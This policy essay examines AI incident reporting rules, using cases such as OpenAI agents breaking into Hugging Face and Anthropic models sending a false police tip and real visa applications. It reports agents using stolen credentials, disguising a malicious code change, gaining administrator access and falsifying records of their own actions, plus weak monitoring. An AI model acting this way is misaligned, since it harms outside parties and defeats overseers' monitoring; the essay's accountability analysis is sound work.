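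Evidence is harder to preserve when the AI agents under investigation can alter records. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents made important changes but cannot rule it out. OpenAI also preserved the main model but locked it away, so the investigators could not run it again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour or do something worse.

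The investigators also lacked the time to read the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The agent analysing this transcript did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. An investigator with more time could have another developer's model repeat the analysis and have people examine the cases where the two analyses differ.

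### Are developers right to withhold information?

Security is a good reason to delay publication, because other attackers can exploit a software flaw if a company describes it before anyone has repaired it. In July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had exploited, and postponed publishing the details until it had finished investigating. By 26 August both OpenAI and Hugging Face had published long technical accounts, so in this case security justified a delay of a few weeks.

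Trade secrets can justify longer secrecy only for some facts. OpenAI removed certain details of the agents' computing budgets, and users lose little by not knowing them. It also removed information about how it had trained and used the main model, which is a greater loss because METR was not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could protect its methods by letting an investigator study the training records and publish only the conclusions.

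When METR asked for a broader set of records on 3 August, OpenAI also argued that collecting them would take substantial extra time, and chose to continue with what the investigators already had. Twelve days later it supplied a nearly complete set. The new records were worth the wait, because they showed METR, among other things, that agents had successfully falsified some entries.

A developer might reasonably refuse to publish examples of weak monitoring, since they could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, what the monitors miss. But this does not justify leaving readers with too favourable an impression. METR's October review of Anthropic shows that an outsider can correct that impression while keeping the examples confidential.

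The most serious objection is that developers will stop inviting investigators if the reports embarrass them. American doctors made a similar argument against publishing hospital errors, and it has some merit as long as investigations are voluntary. The argument was weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had its own records and had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by refusing to cooperate. When agents took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, there was no outside victim to report it. METR was not allowed to examine that incident, and the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

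## What do AI incident laws require, and who sees the reports?

Most AI incident laws require a company to tell an authority what happened, and none of the main ones lets users read the report. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, while California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it.

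NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop at the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Every AI-specific duty in this table is a reporting duty by that definition, and only the securities rule requires disclosure.

| Rule | Who it covers | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
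|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some incidents | National authorities | No right to the report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No right to the report |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary |
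| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | A state office | No right to the report |
| US federal guidance | Developers that choose to follow it | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | Federal agencies | Whatever the developer shares |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the US | Material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | The public | The full filing |

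### The EU's two duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid, but not normally general chatbots. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

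Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Suppose a company hears on 1 March that its recruitment software may have unlawfully rejected women. If it confirms on 5 March that the software was at fault, it must report immediately. If it is still unsure, it has until 16 March and can send an incomplete report first. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of consumer protection law.

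The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. OpenAI's repair of 4 July, which wiped the message board its agents were using, shows how easily a company can destroy evidence by accident. But a rule like this would have helped only if OpenAI had already recognised the incident.

National authorities have seven days to act on a report and must pass it to the European Commission immediately. They can order a dangerous product off the market, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the product's users why.

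The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty in Article 73. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the core high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for most uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal didn't change Article 73's date, but it delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 would have started on time with nothing to apply to. The published text of the article still gives the August 2026 date, so it doesn't establish whether a provider has to report today. The Commission also missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for guidance on the duty, publishing a draft with a reporting template that September.

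For companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, Article 55 matters more. It has been in force since August 2025 and applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has a separate template for these reports.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, defines that phrase as a set of deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The five-day category may explain why OpenAI notified the EU about a break-in that injured nobody.

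The break-in exposed two weaknesses in Article 55. The article covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, so an incident caused entirely by an internal prototype might fall outside it. Such a prototype carried out most of the July attack, although a second OpenAI model also took part. The Commission also could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

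The Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever OpenAI told the AI Office. Officials may use the report to ask questions or demand changes, but a business in Lyon deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its files cannot read it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings, a research institute. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

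The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

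"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is a very high bar. The theft of about $292 million from KelpDAO was large enough to start a run on Aave. Even if an AI agent had carried it out with no human involvement, the loss would have been less than a third of California's threshold for damage.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and no published estimate of its cost comes near $1 billion, so only the fourth category could plausibly have covered it. METR found that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion probably does not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. The behaviour must also have shown a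 "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. A developer can reply that these were small and obvious trials, and experts could easily disagree about the risk. California's officials read the threshold as excluding the incident.

If OpenAI had been required to file a report, the state would have received little information. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item is useful because users cannot observe what a developer does with unreleased models.

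The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general and the emergency office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but must consider the risk to trade secrets and public safety. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers may be able to guess who was involved, but a customer choosing between two AI companies should not have to guess.

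SB 53 also creates a channel for the public to report incidents, according to the bill's text as reproduced by the law firm Sidley. This could help when an outsider notices an incident first, as Hugging Face did. A second channel lets large developers submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The information the law makes public is mostly about future risks. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments. Users can read that report but not the incident reports the developer has sent to the state.

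New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and are exempt from public records law, as in California. If New York's officials interpret their reporting threshold as California's do, an incident like the July break-in would not be reported to either state.

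### When the clock starts

Even a short reporting deadline can allow a long delay, because the clock usually starts when a company discovers an incident, not when it happens. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip had taken roughly two months.

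Nearly all of that delay came before the discovery. Anthropic could have met, or nearly met, a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, and a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the wait by perhaps a week. A shorter deadline does little to reduce the months before a developer learns what its models have done.

Undetected incidents may be common. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that researchers at AI companies think it is possible that hundreds or even thousands of models escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026. That is speculation, but the July attack makes it hard to dismiss, since OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until days after the victim had announced it. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives careless developers an advantage, because developers that monitor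 their agents closely find more incidents they have to report.

### What Washington asks for

The US has no federal law that requires AI developers to report incidents, although the White House has at times spoken as if there were one. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer, the model had been told to fill in a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications.

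A day later, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose such incidents and fix them. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force considered this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority, so compliance depended on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

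At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to build a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael's department is a large customer of the companies that would be reporting. In February it made a deal with OpenAI after a dispute with Anthropic. A developer might hesitate to send an embarrassing report to an official whose department chooses which AI companies to buy from.

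The most careful federal document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), appeared the next day. In it, NIST (the federal standards agency), the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) set out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

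This definition is far broader than California's. It does not require anyone to be hurt, and it covers the Hugging Face break-in and very probably the visa applications. It excludes cases in which an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This distinction is useful to investigators because failures caused by an attacker need different fixes from those that occur unprompted. It may seem arbitrary to users, since an agent that deletes their files does the same damage either way.

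The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June, after which the test continued, would probably qualify. None of the laws in California, New York or the EU clearly requires near misses to be reported, though GovAI, a think tank, has recommended extending reporting regimes to cover them.

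The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance is the only one of these AI-specific instruments that treats telling the public as a normal part of handling an incident, and it is also the only voluntary one. It also recommends independent external auditors. According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not use established incident response firms.

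By November the administration had changed its approach. At a closed meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report serious incidents. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese account citing an anonymous official, says the task force feared that existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news page, says Michael was still discussing the reporting procedure with companies at that meeting.

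The change responds to a real problem. A candid report records what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer notes that this would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. But protection from regulators is a large concession for reports that, like American hospitals' confidential error reports, the public may never see.

Companies may also wonder who will see their reports. NIST's AI centre, which helped write the October guidance, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A technical agency that collects incident reports would use them differently from a political office that negotiates with the same companies. Much of the system also has yet to be built.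 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the agency's report on the May workshop, still lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

Congress could replace all of this with a binding duty, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed any of the three main bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding safety standards for developers to meet beforehand.

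The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to address incidents like the one in July. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice incidents that the company had missed and so could not report under any deadline. But they would report to the government, so users would learn what they found only if the government published it.

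### Anthropic's prospectus

Under securities law, by contrast, reports are public from the start. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, and its filing includes 93 pages of risk factors, the section in which a company must explain what could make its shares a bad investment. Investors who buy in the offering can sue if this section contains a material falsehood or omission, whereas a misleading blog post carries much less legal risk.

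A long risk factors section does not necessarily disclose much. Lawyers write risk factors to protect the company from later lawsuits, and a long list of things that "could" happen does that well. An investor learns little from a warning that models may take unintended actions, because that is true of every developer's models. The investor would learn more from reading that a model had filed 20 visa applications on a live government website, and how long the company took to notice.

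A company cannot safely describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 the publisher Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had called a data breach a hypothetical risk after hackers had stolen student records, though it neither admitted nor denied the findings. The same reasoning should apply to a company whose model has already broken into someone else's systems, but only if the fact is material to investors. Twenty unprocessed visa forms cost Anthropic almost nothing, and a company could reasonably decide that they belong in a safety report rather than a prospectus.

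A prospectus also describes a company at only one point in time. After the company lists its shares, investors rely on its regular reports and on notices of sudden events. Notices of cyber incidents come under Item 1.05, which has produced few filings and leaves companies to decide for themselves whether an incident is material.

### A rule about attacks on the company

Item 1.05 has a more basic limitation for AI developers. It applies to an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The rule was designed for companies that hackers attack. When a company's own model attacks somebody else, the harm falls on systems that the rule does not mention.

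NIST, NSA and CISA make the same distinction in their guidance. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The two can overlap, but an agent can also make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or move physical machinery without compromising any computer. At the May workshop, two months before the break-in, NIST staff had proposed separate categories for attacks on AI and harm caused by AI.

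The table below shows how the rules would treat five events on a plain reading of the definitions. The last column assumes the AI developer is a listed company.

| Event | Federal "control incident" | Report to California | Item 1.05 filing by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | No, according to state officials | Doubtful |
| A model submits real visa applications | Probably | No | No |
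| A model sends the police a false tip | Probably | No | No |
| An attacker tricks an agent into leaking the developer's customer data | No | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Yes, if material |
| An outsider steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes, if material |

The first row is doubtful because the incident had two parts. The break-in jeopardised Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face might have had to file if it were a listed company. OpenAI's agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which fits the rule's definition much better. If OpenAI were listed, it might therefore have had to announce the takeover of its own cluster, which harmed nobody else, but not the break-in that harmed Hugging Face.

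Even then, the incident would have had to be material. The highest estimate for the computing time OpenAI spent on its investigation was $15 million. Against quarterly revenue of $10 billion, that is

15 ÷ 10,000 = 0.15 per cent

The SEC also expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and the risk of lawsuits, and on those grounds the break-in could well have been material. A company that wanted to stay quiet could still have argued that it was not. These rules did not apply to OpenAI in July 2026 because its shares were not publicly traded.

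### Who gets a direct notice

Data breach laws come closest to requiring AI developers to tell users about incidents. Every US state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of their personal data are exposed. In the EU, companies must usually tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. These laws also apply to AI developers, so a chatbot company that exposed its users' conversations would have to notify many of them.

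These notices go to people whose data the incident exposed. Hugging Face's customers might receive one after a break-in, but an OpenAI customer whose data was not involved would not, even though that customer must decide whether to trust OpenAI's agents with more work. Customers making that decision depend on what the developer volunteers, what the victim announces and what journalists find out.

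## What would mandatory AI incident disclosure need in order to change user behaviour?

A mandatory disclosure would have to reach people while they are using the product, show whether the incident affects them and give them something they can do about it. Most parts of a workable design can come from finance, although nobody has tested the combination on users of AI systems.

### When a developer would have to disclose

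The trigger should be a list of events that an outsider could verify. The SEC's materiality test leaves the decision to the company, and most companies now disclose cyber incidents under the voluntary heading instead. A list for AI might include:

- an agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission
- an agent sends an outside organisation something that nobody authorised
- other people gain access to users' conversations or files
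- an AI system contributes to a death, a serious injury or a financial loss above a set amount

The Hugging Face break-in would count under the first item, however serious OpenAI thought it was. People would still argue about whether a system "contributed" to an injury, but that question is about what happened, while judging materiality means forecasting what an incident will cost.

The deadline should be short because well-informed people act before an announcement, as the early selling of tokens after DeFi hacks showed. A first notice could be due four business days after the developer discovers the incident, even if it does not yet know the cause. Some early notices will be wrong, as some early SEC filings were, so the developer should publish corrections wherever it published the original notice so the same people see them.

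Serious incidents should also lead to an investigation by someone whom the developer neither appoints nor pays. An incident could count as serious if it involved a death, a break-in by several agents working together, or any sign that agents had falsified records. The effect of inspecting US auditors suggests that such investigations would make the facts more believable, but the evidence from DeFi gives less reason to expect them to bring customers back.

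### What users would see

Few users will look for a notice on a regulator's website, just as few people download a typical bank's filings. Hygiene scores on Yelp had more effect because diners saw them while choosing a restaurant. An AI notice should likewise appear in the chat window, or on the page where a business sets its agents' permissions.

Developers can already show messages to a small group of users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with building advanced language models and did not tell the affected users. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Tracing who was affected is harder when the developer did not plan the behaviour.

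The notice should state who is affected, because people who cannot tell whether they are affected will guess. After the KelpDAO theft, some Aave depositors accepted a steep discount to exit their positions, probably without knowing how much they stood to lose by staying. An early statement of which markets were exposed, and by how much, might have saved them money.

A disclosure should also include advice on what users should do. They might need to withdraw an agent's access to their email, or recheck the work it did between two dates. Often they won't need to do anything, and the disclosure should state that too.

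The developer should then commit to a remedy by a set date, and someone else should check that the developer carried it out. Some of the exploited DeFi projects had not fixed flaws that their auditors had reported. An AI regulator could copy the board that inspects US auditors, which publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems in time.

At present, outsiders can ask about remedies but can't insist on answers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, again asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office said the company's first response had not addressed this question.

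Finally, users need a practical way to leave. Bank customers whose salary goes into their account are less likely to close it, and people may be similarly reluctant to leave a chatbot that has stored two years of their preferences. Disclosure rules could require developers to let users export their conversations, saved instructions and agent settings in a format that rivals can read. They could also let business customers end a contract without penalty after a severe incident. Users should also be able to switch off the affected feature or return to an earlier model, since many will want to avoid one risk without changing supplier.

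### How many people would act

Suppose a developer with 1,000,000 users discloses an incident in a blog post. The shares in this example are invented to illustrate how quickly the numbers shrink.

| Step | Share who continue | Users left, blog post | Users left, notice in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear about the incident | 20%, or 80% with the notice | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Understand it | 50% | 100,000 | 400,000 |
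| Find it relevant | 40% | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Switch | 25% | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Only 1 per cent of users switch after the blog post, even though no single step loses more than four fifths of them. The notice raises this to 4 per cent. Raising each step to 100 per cent in turn, with the others unchanged, shows which one limits the result.

| Step raised to 100% | Users who switch, starting from the blog post | Users who switch, starting from the notice |
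|---|---|---|
| Hear | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Understand | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Find relevant | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Switch | 40,000 | 160,000 |

When a company discloses an incident only in a blog post, few users switch, mainly because too few hear about it. Once the notice is in the product, better publicity can add at most 10,000 switchers, while easier switching could add up to 120,000. A law that required prominent notices but didn't make switching easier would soon stop increasing the number of users who switch.

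The fourfold gain is probably optimistic. People who hear about an incident from the news may follow such matters closely, while many of the 600,000 who learn of it only from the notice will care less. If those 600,000 are half as likely to find the incident relevant, 15,000 of them switch instead of 30,000, and the total falls from 40,000 to 25,000. The calculation also assumes that everyone believes the notice. If only 70 per cent of those who understand it also believe it, the original 40,000 falls to 28,000, so a credible investigation could matter as much as clear wording.

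Disclosure should not aim for a high number of switchers, because if an incident affects 2 per cent of users, a good notice would lead most of the other 98 per cent to conclude correctly that it does not concern them. Users can also respond without switching, for example by tightening their agents' permissions. A regulator could ask developers how many customers did this in the month before a notice and in the month after, which would show whether those who stayed had become more careful.

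### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

During an automated test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, from the Philadelphia police, had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

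The AI's false tip to the police went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October along with several others, without naming the police force. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried the same day.

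Under the design above, the second item on the list of triggers would cover this incident, and the notice could contain these facts.

| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| What happened | During an internal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real homicide |
| Date of the incident | 18 July 2026 |
| Date Anthropic discovered it | 28 September 2026 |
| Date Anthropic told the police | 7 October 2026, according to the police |
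| Who is affected | The police, whose system treated the tip as spam. Anthropic knows of no customer data involved |
| What users should do | Chat users: nothing. Businesses with agents on the web: require a person's approval before an agent submits a form |
| Known cause | The instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general |
| Remedy | No live internet access in internal evaluations until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring works |
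| Check on the remedy | A date, and the name of an outside checker |
| Rate | Unauthorised submissions per million test runs |

Anthropic would still have to supply the last two rows. Its remedy has a condition but no date, and the company decides when the condition is met. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its own tests. That is encouraging, but a tool built after an incident should catch that incident, so it would be more useful to test whether the tools catch new ones.

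The three dates matter because they distinguish different failures. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another 9 to tell the police, a total of 81 days. The police's complaint about a two-month delay combines the two periods. A deadline of four business days from discovery would have expired on Friday 2 October and saved five days. Only better monitoring could have removed most of the other 76 days.

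Even the third date is in dispute. A note at the end of Anthropic's report gives it as 8 October, when the company had finished its technical review. According to news coverage cited by Bot Mutiny, the two sides met that day, so they may be counting different conversations. A required field with a fixed definition, such as the date of the first message to the affected party, would settle the dispute.

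A notice about this incident would be useful to a company that lets agents work on the web. Anthropic had given the model a list of forbidden actions, and the model did something that was not on the list. A customer who learned this might give its agents a list of permitted actions instead. Hardly anyone should stop using a chatbot because of this incident, and interrupting every Claude user with a notice would be a mistake.

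### Comparing developers by their rates

Users also need to know how many incidents a developer has relative to how much people use its systems. A developer with ten incidents in a billion tasks has a better record than one with five in 50 million, but the raw counts suggest the opposite.

Incident rates require a common definition of use. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It later found a fourth, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and found no others as severe.

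3 ÷ 141,000 ≈ 2.1 per 100,000 transcripts

4 ÷ 481,000,000 ≈ 0.8 per 100 million transcripts

The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, although they cover nearly the same incidents. Both are correct, but the first is based only on hacking tests with possible internet access, while the second also includes a great deal of unrelated work. A regulator would have to specify the unit of use and require separate rates for chat, customers' agents and internal tests.

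Incident rates are also unreliable when incidents are rare. Suppose one developer has four incidents in 400 million tasks and another has one in 200 million, half the first's rate. If both had the same true rate of one incident per 100 million tasks, the second developer would still have a 41 per cent chance of recording one incident or none. Published rates therefore need an uncertainty range, and the most serious incidents may be too few to rank developers at all.

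A more serious objection is that comparing incident rates disadvantages the developers who look hardest for incidents. Suppose developer A has 10 incidents in a year and detects 90 per cent of them, while developer B has 30 over the same amount of use and detects 10 per cent. A reports nine and B reports three. Users who trusted those figures would move to B, which had three times as many incidents.

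One way to correct for this is to measure detection itself. An outside checker could plant realistic fake incidents in each developer's logs and count how many the developer finds. If A finds 90 per cent and B finds 10 per cent, the checker can estimate the true totals:

A: 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10

B: 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30

The estimate would be rough, because planted incidents may be easier or harder to find than real ones and B's figure depends on only three cases. But it would give B a reason to improve its monitoring, which a raw count does not. Outside scrutiny already helps with detection. Anthropic's first scan missed the transcripts containing the fourth break-in, and the company came across them in August while gathering material for METR.

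### Would a simple grade work better?

Most users won't compare rates with ranges, so a regulator might prefer to give each developer a letter grade, as Los Angeles County does for restaurants. Restaurant grades are the best-known success story for simple ratings, but only some of the evidence for them has held up. Jin and Leslie's 2003 findings that diners favoured A-graded restaurants and that inspection scores rose still stand, but their claim that fewer people fell ill has looked weak since Ho and colleagues re-examined it in 2019.

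A grade may therefore change what customers choose and what inspectors record without achieving its purpose. An AI grade could fail this way if developers learned to score well on what inspectors measured but still had just as many incidents. A simple mark can mean very little, as with DeFi's "audited" badge.

A regulator could publish the rates and detection scores for a few years before it awarded any letter grades. A grade based on those scores would be worth having if developers with good scores went on to have fewer incidents. Otherwise, it would move customers between developers without directing them to safer ones.

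### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI, made seven recommendations in September 2026 for changing the reporting rules in US states and the EU. It points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

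| Recommendation | Who would benefit most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | Other developers | They can fix a weakness before it causes harm |
| Report incidents from training, evaluation and internal use | Both | Users cannot observe these, and other developers run similar tests |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Both | Users get a more credible account, and developers learn the cause |
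| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Victims and investigators | Hugging Face did not at first know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators | They cannot reconstruct events from deleted records |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Other developers | They would hear more about what went wrong |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Both | Users benefit if someone publishes the results of the checks |

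None of the seven is a notice to users. This is reasonable because GovAI wants to make sure that developers and authorities learn from incidents, and learning may prevent more harm than switching. A ChatGPT user could do very little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but another developer could check its own test environments the same week.

Two of the recommendations that seem most technical, making agents traceable and preserving records, are also needed to inform users. No developer has to send a notice about an agent that nobody can trace to its developer, and a notice written without records will contain guesses. OpenAI lost such records when its repair of 4 July cleared its agents' message board.

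Users should probably see near misses only as yearly totals. Engineers can learn a lot from a report that an agent tried a forbidden action and failed, but a customer who saw hundreds of these reports would have trouble telling them from reports of real harm.

### Candour and the fear of lawsuits

Developers will report incidents less frankly if a regulator or plaintiff can use the reports against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed reporting in nine US industries where accidents can kill, including aviation and nuclear power. It found that reporting systems rarely both teach safety lessons and hold companies accountable, because the two aims call for opposite design choices. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them for doing so. The paper suggests that policymakers may need a separate system for each aim.

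A safe harbour is a promise that the authorities will not use a report against the company that made it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends safe harbours where reporting is part of a regulatory regime. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests something like a bond, which developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. A developer might deposit $50 million and recover $10 million a year for five years. That is a small sum for a company with OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion a quarter, so the bond would have to be much larger to change its behaviour.

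Some developers are already fairly candid without legal protection. In its July account of the break-ins, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. An outside partner's setup error had in fact connected the machines to the internet. A company that markets itself on safety has a commercial reason to write this way, so others may not do the same. The congressional letter also suggests that even a candid account can leave out things outsiders want to know.

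The best compromise is to protect the analysis of an incident but not the facts. Developers would publish the notice, with the incident's dates and effects, and could face penalties if it was late or false. They would also send regulators a longer analysis of what their engineers got wrong, and regulators could not base a fine on it. Anyone harmed could still sue and obtain the original logs, but not the analysis. Some lawsuits would be harder to win as a result, because the analysis would be the most revealing document. A pilot with an end date, as GovAI proposes, would show whether the reports were good enough to justify this drawback.

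### Attackers, fatigue and less open rivals

A notice can help attackers if it describes a flaw that still exists. In one case Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to reach the server behind it. If Anthropic had named the government before the tokens were changed, others could have done the same. Anthropic withheld the names of all the organisations for this reason, and because the organisations asked it to.

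But users only need to know that an agent found a credential and used it without permission, so that they can check what their own agents can read. The regulator can withhold the rest, including the name and the method, until the owner has repaired the flaw, with a final date after which publication is automatic. In the Philadelphia case, security did not require even that delay, because the tip form was open to everyone.

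Too many notices would undo the benefit of putting them in the product. If people saw notices so often that they began closing them unread, and the share who took in the message fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the number who switched would drop from 40,000 back to 10,000. Notices should therefore interrupt only the people an incident affects, or everyone if it is severe. Other incidents should go in a public log that buyers and journalists can search.

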